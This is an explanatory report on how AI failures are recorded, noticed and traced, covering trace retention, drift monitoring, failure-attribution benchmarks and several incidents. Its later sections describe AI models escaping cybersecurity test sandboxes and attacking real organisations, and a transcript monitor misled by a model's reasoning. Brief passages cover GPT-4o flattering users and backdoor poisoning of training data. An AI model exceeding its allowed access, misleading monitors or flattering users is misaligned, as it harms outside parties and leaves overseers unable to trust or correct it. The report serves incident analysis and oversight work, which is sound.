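Recording can be fairly cheap. Cloudflare's paid plan includes 20 million events a month and charges $0.60 for each further million, where every span counts as an event. If the shop's agents handled 100,000 requests a day with 40 spans each, they would produce 120 million events in a 30-day month, and the extra 100 million would cost

100 × $0.60 = $60.

The real bill might be higher because the platform also counts internal spans that its agent dashboard doesn't show. Other services charge by the size of the data. According to *Your Agent Traces Are Lying* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, agents produce 10 to 50 times as many spans as traditional services, and the spans are larger because they contain prompts and answers.

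Companies often save money by keeping only a random sample of traces. If the shop keeps 10 percent, there is a 10 percent chance that it kept the trace of this refund. Even if the old policy had caused five wrong refunds, the chance of having at least one of their traces would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. Choosing traces after each run ends, and keeping those with errors, would also miss this refund because it raised no error. It would be safer to keep the trace of every run that moves money.

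How long the shop keeps its traces matters at least as much. Cloudflare stores them for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan, so the trace of the refund would be gone a month before the accountant looked for it. Suppose that silent failures take 30 days to notice on average, and that on any given day an unnoticed failure is equally likely to come to light. The chance that a trace still exists when somebody needs it is then

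1 − e^(−*r*/30),

where *r* is the number of days the company keeps it. This gives 21 percent for seven days, 63 percent for 30 days and 95 percent for 90 days. Other patterns of discovery would change the figures, but a retention period that suits crashes will often be too short for silent failures.

Ezell and colleagues accept that companies can't keep all records forever. They propose that companies keep records for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and set longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. These agreements protect the customer's secrets, but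 they can make a full investigation impossible unless the customer keeps its own records.

Privacy is the best argument for keeping less. Customers put addresses, health problems and passwords into messages, and a store of complete transcripts would be valuable to a thief. But the policy document, the prompt version and the supervisor's approval screen need not contain anything private about the customer, and in this case they were enough to find the cause. The shop could keep them for a year and delete the customer's messages after a month. Deleting a message doesn't break the hash chain if the chain covers only a hash of the message. Anthropic lets business customers send the traces from its office add-ins to their own servers, so that they control retention and encryption. When an incident needs reporting, Ezell and colleagues suggest that the report include a redacted version of the logs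 and that the developer keep the full logs for investigators.

Records can also be used against the company that keeps them. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes firms that had documented the need for a control but never introduced it. The record hurt them with regulators and could affect their insurance cover. She advises firms to record why they are postponing the fix, what protects them in the meantime and when they will review the problem. LevelBlue sells help with incidents, so it benefits when firms take records seriously, but the advice is sensible. Deleting the record of a missing control would leave the risk in place, and a firm without records may be unable to show a regulator that it took reasonable care.

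Many firms don't know which records they have. Wityak's clients have often promised her logs, then told her three days later that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. The shop could check its own records by picking an ordinary refund from five weeks ago and trying to find out which version of the policy the agent had read.

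## Why do recorded AI failures go unnoticed?

The online shop that paid a refund against its own rules recorded the cause within seconds, but nobody looked for it until an accountant noticed the mistake five weeks later. Software can easily raise an alarm over a crash or a declined payment, because those events leave distinctive log entries. A mistaken refund leaves the same kinds of entries as a correct one. Somebody can only tell them apart by knowing what the right decision would have been, which a log rarely includes.

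### Late, missing and one-sided outcomes

An AI system's errors can go unnoticed when the right answers only become known later. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays, but a faulty model could approve bad loans for months before the first missed payments. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven group discussions with 37 people who work on such systems at six organisations in banking, e-commerce and technology. In two of the discussions, participants said that delayed feedback kept them from checking their models within a reasonable time.

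With other systems, the operator never learns whether a decision was correct. If the shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may complain or shop elsewhere, but a customer who wrongly receives one has no reason to complain. A shop that relied on complaints would therefore hear only about wrongful refusals, and might conclude that its agent was too strict when it was too generous.

Acting on a system's prediction can also hide whether it was correct. A bank that rejects a loan applicant never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to be readmitted, nurses phone all of them, and only 10 come back. The model may have been wrong about the other 90, or the calls may have kept them out of hospital, and the records look the same either way.

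One team in the study avoided this problem by making predictions for part of its traffic without acting on them. If the hospital left 20 of its flagged patients without a call and 12 of them came back, it would have good evidence that the model was identifying the right people, but it would also have withheld help from patients who needed it. In two sessions, participants said regulation or business risk ruled out this kind of experiment.

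### Telling 3 percent from 2 percent

Suppose the shop has staff check 100 randomly chosen refund decisions a day. The agent normally gets 2 percent of them wrong, and an outdated policy document raises this to 3 percent. The staff would find an average of three mistakes a day instead of two. But even at the old rate, they would find three or more on about a third of days, so a day with three mistakes is only weak evidence that the error rate has risen.

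A standard formula gives the number of cases the shop has to check before and after the change:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real change. For 2 and 3 percent, the answer is about 3,800 cases in each period, or 38 days of checking. Smaller changes take far longer to detect and larger ones hardly any time.

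| Error rate rises from 2 percent to | Cases to check in each period | Days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 percent | 21,100 | 211 |
| 3 percent | 3,800 | 38 |
| 4 percent | 1,140 | 11 |
| 10 percent | 130 | 1.3 |

If the shop has checked enough old decisions to know the 2 percent rate almost exactly, about 1,750 new cases are enough. Collecting them still takes two and a half weeks, and checking them at five minutes each is a full-time job for one person. Any delay in learning the outcomes adds to that time. A hospital that waits eight weeks for outcomes, as can happen with one of the systems Kopanitsa described, would need more than three months to notice a rise from 2 to 3 percent at 100 cases a day.

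Failures that affect only some people are even harder to notice. If the error rate rises from 2 to 3 percent only for one in twenty customers, a random check of 100 decisions includes about five decisions about those customers, so the shop would need more than two years to detect the change. It could check more of their decisions, but only if it already suspected that they were affected.

### Watching the inputs instead

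Many teams watch a model's inputs for changes, because inputs are available immediately and nobody has to judge whether they are correct. A drift monitor stores how often each value occurred in the training data or an earlier period. It calculates the same frequencies for the latest day or week and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit.

This can be much faster than measuring errors. The pedestrian detector that did badly on rainy nights missed 25 percent of pedestrians then, compared with 1 percent in daylight and about 2 percent overall. If autumn doubled the rainy-night share of pedestrians from 4 to 8 percent, the overall figure would become

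0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 25% ≈ 2.9%.

Measuring that increase directly would require checking about 4,000 pedestrians in each period. The change in the share of rainy nights would be detectable after about 550 pedestrians, and it could be measured from the car's clock and rain sensor without anyone looking at images.

However, a change in the inputs does not always cause a failure. If the share of one-way streets doubled and the detector worked as well on them as on other streets, the monitor would still raise the same alarm.

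An AI system can start giving wrong answers even when the distribution of its inputs stays the same. When the shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30, its customers kept sending the same kinds of messages about purchases of the same age, but the right answer changed for everyone who had bought something between 31 and 60 days earlier. A serious data fault can also leave the distribution of each feature unchanged. If a hospital's software attached each patient's test results to the next patient on the list, the same values would all still be present. A monitor that examined features one at a time would miss the fault, even though most of the predictions would use the wrong person's data.

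False alarms are the more common complaint. A team that tested each of the 126 features in the Mayo Clinic's palliative care model at the 5 percent level would expect about six alarms at every check even if nothing had changed. With enough data, the tests would also flag real changes too small to matter. Participants in most of Leest and colleagues' sessions said they could easily see that a distribution had shifted, but struggled to tell whether the cause was a technical fault or a holiday or sales campaign.

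Teams described a few ways to tell real faults from other changes. One team reacted only when several signals moved together, such as a rise in missing values and a shift in the predictions. Another knew that about 5 percent of its cases should be positive, so a jump to 20 percent would be a clear warning. Teams also compared groups of customers. In one case, every group's predictions shifted at once, though in different ways, which suggested an internal fault rather than a change in the market. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied data.

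A team that reacts to every shift can also create a failure. One participant described a temporary event that affected the training data. The team retrained the model, which adapted to the event and performed worse once the event ended.

### What teams record and what they miss

Leest and colleagues counted how many of the seven sessions mentioned each kind of information that teams record systematically.

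| What the team records | Sessions (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Summaries of the model's predictions | 6 |
| Summaries of the inputs as the model receives them | 5 |
| Actions that follow from the predictions | 4 |
| Observed outcomes, such as sales | 4 |
| Quality of the raw source data | 2 |
| A map of how data flows from source to model | 2 |

Teams most often watched the predictions, which react to almost any serious fault but don't show where it began. The most common faults were in the data and often began in another team's systems. One participant discovered an empty feature only because the model had started to process fewer requests. Another team took a few months to notice that one of its own filters was excluding a quarter of its data.

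Many of the missing records concerned how one change was connected to another. A participant said that their team tracked configuration versions but did not automatically compare version changes with changes in the predictions. The team therefore had the evidence for a diagnosis, but somebody had to think to look for it. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change at the start of its data pipeline.

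People often knew what the output should look like but had not written it down. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said, meaning that other staff got in touch when a result looked odd. This method usually misses silent failures because their results don't look odd to anyone.

The counts are approximate. Leest and colleagues asked people about their practices but did not inspect dashboards or alerts, so they may have missed things that a team records but nobody mentioned. They also recruited people involved in monitoring, partly through online groups about running machine learning systems, so organisations that don't monitor their models are probably underrepresented.

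### A sepsis model that hospitals had not checked

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how long a failure can last when predictions and outcomes are both recorded but nobody compares them. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. An external validation published in 2021, in which researchers outside Epic tested the model on patients Epic had not used, found that it performed poorly. Results of external validations have since varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROC values from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

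The hospitals using the model had most of the evidence in their own files, in the model's scores and in patient records that could show who later developed sepsis. But those records have no field for when sepsis began, so somebody has to choose a definition, work out when each patient first met it, and count only the scores from before that moment. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing this work.

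The timing matters because a score is of little use once a doctor has recognised the illness. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Counting those scores in a test would overstate how well the model gave warning. Wong and colleagues list both this input and outcome labels that did not follow clinical criteria among the possible reasons why Epic's own results were better than other people's.

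In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune to their own patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Even so, when they set the alert threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged visits involved sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another system's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms.

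In their validation, they also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. This removed 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, so the study can't show how well the model would have worked for those patients.

In August 2025, four years after the published warning, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Some of those still using the old version may have checked it on their own patients and found that it worked well enough, but it seems unlikely that all of them had.

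### Three bugs at Anthropic

A company that runs its own model can also take weeks to notice a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the servers that run its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began to go to servers set up for much longer inputs, and users got worse answers. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and began to investigate only late in the month.

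The table of sample sizes helps explain this delay. If 2 percent of answers are normally bad and the fault spoiled half of the good answers among the misrouted requests, the overall rate would rise only to about 2.4 percent, and detecting that rise would take some 21,000 checked answers in each period. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16 percent of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. On the same assumptions, about 10 percent of all answers would then have been bad, and 130 checks would have been enough to detect the increase.

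The fault also affected people unevenly, which the average did not show. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others had none. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

Two other bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word. The second bug depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether an engineer had switched on the debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers had patched a similar problem in December 2024. They removed the patch in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the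 patch had also been hiding the deeper bug.

Anthropic's routine tests missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company knew about the complaints but had no clear way to connect them with its recent changes. Leest and colleagues found the same problem elsewhere. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked the increase to that day's traffic change. Anthropic deployed the fix for the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

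Privacy rules also made the bugs harder to diagnose. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed in order to find or reproduce the bugs. The postmortem doesn't estimate how long this delayed them. Anthropic did not propose dropping the limits, which protect users, but promised debugging tools that respect them and continuous quality tests on the live system.

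Live tests avoid much of the conflict, because a company can send its own questions, with known answers, through the same servers as everybody else's. If 0.8 percent of requests go astray, the chance that at least one of 500 test questions does so is

1 − 0.992^500 ≈ 98%.

A single bad answer could still look like ordinary variation, so the company would also need to record which server had handled each question.

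Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another series of complaints, from the following spring, to three separate product changes, all resolved by 20 April 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. The servers and models were unaffected this time, so tests of those alone would have found nothing wrong.

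### An update that passed its tests

The overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different kind of silent failure, because the company tested that version before release without measuring how much it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in most offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version.

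OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company's release process had no test for it. In the traceability tables that safety engineers use, this requirement would have had an empty cell in the test column.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. If so, the training and the test both favored the same fault. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users responded positively.

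OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and knew by Sunday that the model's behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday. The failure became obvious quickly because the update reached far more people than the A/B test had, and a user could recognise the flattery in a single conversation. Anthropic took weeks to notice its misrouted requests because they were a small share of the traffic and the bad answers looked like mistakes Claude sometimes makes.

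### Transcripts nobody had read

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic found much more serious failures in transcripts it had stored for months. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company regularly tests its models' hacking skills in exercises where they must break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built these exercises.

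Anthropic looked for incidents in its own test runs only because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic started to search 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. In one incident, Claude had published a malicious software package that then ran on 15 real computers.

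It took one day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, so the main obstacle was evidently the lack of a reason to search. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have watched the logs in real time or reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. Reading a few transcripts at random would have helped little, though. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a reviewer who picked 1,000 would have had a 4 percent chance of including one, and would have needed about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations that Claude attacked, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

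The search also missed a batch of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while collecting material for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate. The transcripts recorded a fourth intrusion, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The July search could not have found it because nobody had realised that those runs also had internet access.

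Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, which identify machines on the internet. Claude then reviewed more closely the 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, that the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

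People could not have done that review. At one minute each, 9.2 million transcripts would take about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work for one person. The runs that mattered most, those in the four incidents, each contained 10 to 34 hours of activity, far too much to review in a minute. If Claude wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would still have more than 9,000 false alarms to read.

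### What a search for known signs can miss

The wider search is good evidence about whether Anthropic's models had broken into other real systems over the internet, but it provides much less evidence about other failures. An agent that invented its test results, or quietly damaged a program inside its own test environment, might leave no web address for the first scan to find. The first scan also had to pass on many harmless runs because they contained web addresses.

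Even for intrusions, it is hard to say how many the search would have missed. It found all four known incidents again, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 80 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 41 percent of the time (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41), and one that catches half would do so about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after studying these incidents, so they were probably easier for it to find than an unfamiliar one would be.

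Searching for wording found in known incidents can miss others. In two of the earlier incidents, the models had written in their reasoning that the internet they could see was simulated, so a searcher might reasonably have looked for such remarks. That search would have missed the January incident. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model in January never described its surroundings as a simulation. It treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its reasoning and considered that they might belong to somebody else in only 1 percent.

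A reviewer may also read the right transcript but miss the failure because they trust the AI's mistaken account of the situation. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage and recklessness, on the three incidents from July. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the run that produced the malicious package. Claude had repeatedly written that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed Claude's reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

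Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In another of the incidents, the monitor flagged the run, but Anthropic thinks it probably wouldn't have if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. A company could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and review any transcript that either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms. Anthropic also relied too heavily at first on what the models had written to explain why they acted as they did, and later revised its account.

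Reading transcripts at random is better for finding failures that nobody has thought of, provided they are fairly common. If 1 percent of transcripts contained an unfamiliar kind of failure, someone who carefully read 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example. Random reading and targeted searches could both miss a failure that is rare and unfamiliar.

Companies can at least measure how well their searches find failures they can imagine. They could add invented incidents to a copy of their transcripts, much as Queen and colleagues planted errors in a research paper, and count how many the search finds. People who didn't design the search should write the incidents, because its designers would tend to include the signs it already looks for.

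## How is the cause of an AI failure found from its records?

An investigator with good records can look for the cause of an AI failure by putting events in order, comparing the failing system with the last version that worked, and rerunning the failed decision with one thing changed. The latest update and the reasons the model wrote before it acted are sensible places to start, but either can point to the wrong cause, and then the repair leaves the real fault in place.

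### Was it the prompt or the model?

Suppose the online shop has removed the outdated returns policy from its search index, but its refund agent develops a new fault. The shop takes back only unworn shoes. On 20 March an accountant finds that the agent has refunded a customer who said she had worn hers for two weeks.

The investigator first builds a timeline from the traces and the change log, placing each failure at the time it happened, which may be long before anyone noticed. Here the traces show that the agent first refunded worn shoes on 4 March. The payment tool the shop introduced on 12 March can't have caused the earlier refunds, though it looked suspicious to anyone counting back from the accountant's discovery. On the night of 3 March, however, the shop both replaced prompt 17 with prompt 18 and switched to a newer model.

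The last good version combined prompt 17 with the old model, so the investigator has only two differences to examine. A real system may have dozens. If there were 64 changes in a known order, the investigator could test the version halfway through to find which half contained the change that caused the failure. Repeating this on the remaining changes would identify it in six tests. Each test would need many runs, because the agent doesn't make the mistake every time.

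To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model, the investigator reruns the decision on the stored request 100 times with each combination of prompt and model. The agent receives the stored tool results, so no money moves. The table shows the number of wrong refunds for each combination, using invented figures.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 17 | 3 | 5 |
| Prompt 18 | 38 | 42 |

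Changing the prompt adds 35 wrong refunds with the old model and 37 with the new one. Changing the model adds two or four, which could easily be chance. The new prompt therefore caused the increase, although it doesn't explain the few mistakes the agent was already making with prompt 17.

A single rerun could have misled the investigator. With prompt 18 and the old model, the agent correctly refuses the refund 62 percent of the time, so an investigator who restored the old model and tried the request once would probably see it refuse and blame the new model.

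If the agent had made three mistakes with neither change, five with one, six with the other and 42 with both, the main cause would have been the combination. Neither change would have done much harm alone, and undoing either one would have stopped most of the failures. A successful rollback therefore would not prove that the change was the whole cause. OpenAI suspected a combination of this kind when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

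Prompt 18 differs from prompt 17 in several sentences, and the investigator suspects one that tells the agent to keep loyal customers happy. She removes only that sentence and reruns the request. If the mistakes fall from 42 to about five in 100, the sentence was necessary for most of them. Adding it to prompt 17 would show whether it is also enough to cause the mistakes. She should repeat both tests with other requests, since these runs all concern one pair of shoes.

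### When the test is at fault

Investigators need a suspected cause before they can test it in an experiment, and they often find one by reading logs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a benchmark test. The inputs include the task, the available tools and every instruction from the test's designers and the model's provider. The execution is the cycle in which the model reasons, calls a tool and receives the result. The outputs are the final answer and how it was graded.

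Including the grade in the record matters because an apparent failure may be the grader's mistake. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that led the evaluation organisation METR to underestimate one Claude model by 16 percent on a set of tasks. An investigator who examined only the agent's steps would have looked for a fault in the agent when the fault was in the scoring.

The researchers tried the method on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They first searched the results of 13 models for tasks that almost every model failed, especially those on which the better models did worse. Language models then judged, without seeing the original grade, whether the agent's answer should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted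 the airline's policy; in eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or the grading was wrong.

The researchers used a strict measure, the share of tasks that a model completes correctly in all five of five attempts. The models averaged 20.8 percent on the full test and 40.0 percent on the 25 sound tasks. Both figures amount to about ten tasks, so the models almost never passed a flawed task consistently. Some of the rise was expected, because the researchers had used very low success rates to help find errors in the tasks. But another group had already reported many of the same errors, so the researchers were probably not just excusing the models.

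Reading the logs also uncovered failures that the overall scores had hidden. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, though their overall scores were about the same. The refund agent's owner would want to know about this difference before choosing between the two models.

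Patterns in logs can still mislead. If the agents that apologise most also make the most mistakes, the apologies may be a response to difficult customers and unrelated to the errors. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators not to claim that a behaviour causes failures unless they have run an experiment or something close to one.

### Which agent, and at which step?

When several agents work together, the investigator has to find where in a long transcript the trouble began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first labels.

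The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. Giving it the whole transcript at once worked best for finding the agent, with 53.5 percent accuracy, but it found the right step only about 9 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing. Showing it the transcript one step at a time worked best for finding the step, with 14.2 percent accuracy, but it then identified the right agent in only about a third of cases.

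Fuller records make the cause of a failure considerably easier to find. The Who&When benchmark stores mainly what each agent wrote, without the full instructions and messages it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21 percent of its failures from such records. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with complete inputs, outputs and system settings. With only the outputs, an AI investigator found the right agent in 54 percent of cases and the right step in 17 percent. With the full records, it found the right agent in 66 percent and the right step in 30 percent. Letting it also rerun parts of the failed task raised the figure for the step by another three percentage points.

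Even with full records, early mistakes were hard to find. In one of the three systems that Chen, Wang and colleagues studied, the AI investigator found 52 percent of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8 percent of those in the first third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later step fails, and the later step is easier to blame.

The benchmarks also define the right answer differently. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. TraceElephant blames the step at which the failure became inevitable, so if a later component was supposed to catch the error and didn't, that component is responsible. For the shop's earlier refund under the outdated policy, the policy search would be to blame under the first rule, but the supervisor's approval might be under the second. The scores therefore measure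 agreement with one rule for assigning blame, and a company may need to correct both steps to prevent the next failure.

Real traces often contain several errors. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces, almost six per trace, and models were asked to give the type and location of each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent. Newer models might do much better.

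Zheng, Wu and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026) tested recent models on Who&When's short transcripts, which average nine steps, and its long ones, which average 29. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (*ASCon*, 2026) instead trained a model specifically to attribute failures.

| Test | Best result for the agent | Best result for the step |
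|---|---|---|
| Who&When, GPT-4o in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, short transcripts, 2026 models | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long transcripts, 2026 models | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| ASCon, on other test data | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues seem to have tested only about 28 long transcripts, so each one accounts for 3.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 found 39.3 percent of the steps in those transcripts and Claude Opus 5 found 35.7 percent, a gap that would be just one transcript. Jiang and colleagues used a different test, which may have been easier or harder than Who&When. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an ordinary language model working from a prompt, found 33 percent of the steps on Jiang and colleagues' test, so training does seem to help. It is less certain how well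 a trained investigator copes with an unfamiliar system.

An AI tool that picks the wrong step as the cause of a failure in a third to a half of cases is still useful if people treat its answer as a hypothesis to test. They could correct the step it names, rerun the rest of the task many times and see whether the failures stop. These tools may also be better at finding patterns than at explaining single failures. In one of the systems that Zhang and colleagues studied, all three of their methods identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, despite many mistakes on individual transcripts.

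### From a behaviour back to the training data

If the reruns show that the model itself is at fault, investigators then look for the training examples it learned the behaviour from. The clearest definition of an example's influence is how the model's behaviour would change if the developer retrained it without that example. Repeating this for every example in a large dataset would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the influence instead. A common approach calculates how an example would have shifted the model's weights during training, and whether that shift makes the output under investigation more likely.

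Such estimates are approximate, and even an exact one can miss the cause of a fault when many training examples teach the same thing. Suppose the shop had trained its own refund model, and 300 examples taught it the old 60-day limit. Removing any one of them would hardly change the model's answers, because the other 299 would still teach that limit, so each example would seem almost harmless. The shop would have to measure the influence of the whole group, which requires somebody to suspect that the examples belong together.

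A simpler method is to search the training data for text that matches the model's answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models by finding passages that match parts of an answer word for word. Anyone can read the matching documents and judge whether they are relevant. But a match shows only that the text was available in training, and the model might have produced the same phrase without it. A search for "60 days" would also miss an example that says "two months". And the method needs access to the training data, which most developers of leading models don't publish.

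Investigators face a harder problem if someone has deliberately poisoned the data, for example by adding examples that make the model approve any refund request containing a certain phrase. In one forensic approach, the investigator starts from a successful attack and divides the training data into groups. They remove one group's effect from the model, by retraining or by an approximation that takes less computation, and check whether the phrase still works. If it does, that group is probably clean, and the search continues in the rest. An attacker can frustrate this by spreading enough poison across many groups that removing any one leaves the attack intact. Even if the search finds the poisoned examples, the shop would need a record of where its data came from to learn who added them and whether they meant harm.

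### What the model wrote before it acted

An agent's transcript can include its chain of thought, the reasoning text that it writes before acting. This text can quickly rule out an explanation for a failure. In one of the four intrusions that Anthropic found in its hacking tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website and was looking at real users, which makes it hard to argue that the model had mistaken the company it broke into for a simulation.

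But a model's stated reasoning can leave out something that influenced its decision. Researchers can measure this by adding an influence themselves. Suppose the shop takes 100 refund requests and adds a note to each saying that the customer is a friend of the owner. The agent then approves 30 more of them than it did without the note, but its reasoning mentions the note in only ten of the approved cases. The note therefore changed at least 20 decisions without being mentioned in the reasoning. This method can only test influences that somebody has thought of.

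A model's answers may also leave out information that its internal calculations contain. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of small language models as they processed failed transcripts. When asked to identify the failing step in short transcripts, the model Qwen 7B was right at most 14 percent of the time, while a probe of its internal activity was right 48 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on labelled failures while the model was only given a prompt. Even so, it suggests that asking a model what went wrong can miss much of the information available inside it.

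### Anthropic revises its explanation

When Anthropic investigated the intrusions, it first relied on Claude's reasoning and then tested it. In its report of 30 July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. The main evidence that Claude believed this was that it had written so in its reasoning.

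In September the company changed its account. It now thinks the models were reckless in pursuing the task and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Much of the new evidence came from rerunning edited transcripts. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic started from around the point in the transcript where the model found the real company, changed what the model saw, and counted how often it still acted against that company's systems.

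| What the researchers added to the transcript | Share of reruns with action against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A domain record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

In the reruns, more evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behaviour, while evidence that the attack was unauthorised changed it a lot. This fits the transcript, in which the model already treated the company as real but rarely addressed whether it had permission. Reading the transcript alone could have suggested that explanation, but the reruns also showed that a clearer prohibition would have changed what the model did.

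The results for Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious software package, were more troubling. When the model was about to commit to this plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. But it continued outside the test environment in about 45 percent of reruns with or without this evidence. If the belief that everything was simulated had been driving the behaviour, weakening that belief should have made the behaviour less common.

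The belief did affect the model's behavior, though. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have needed near certainty before stopping, which is a different fault from failing to notice the evidence.

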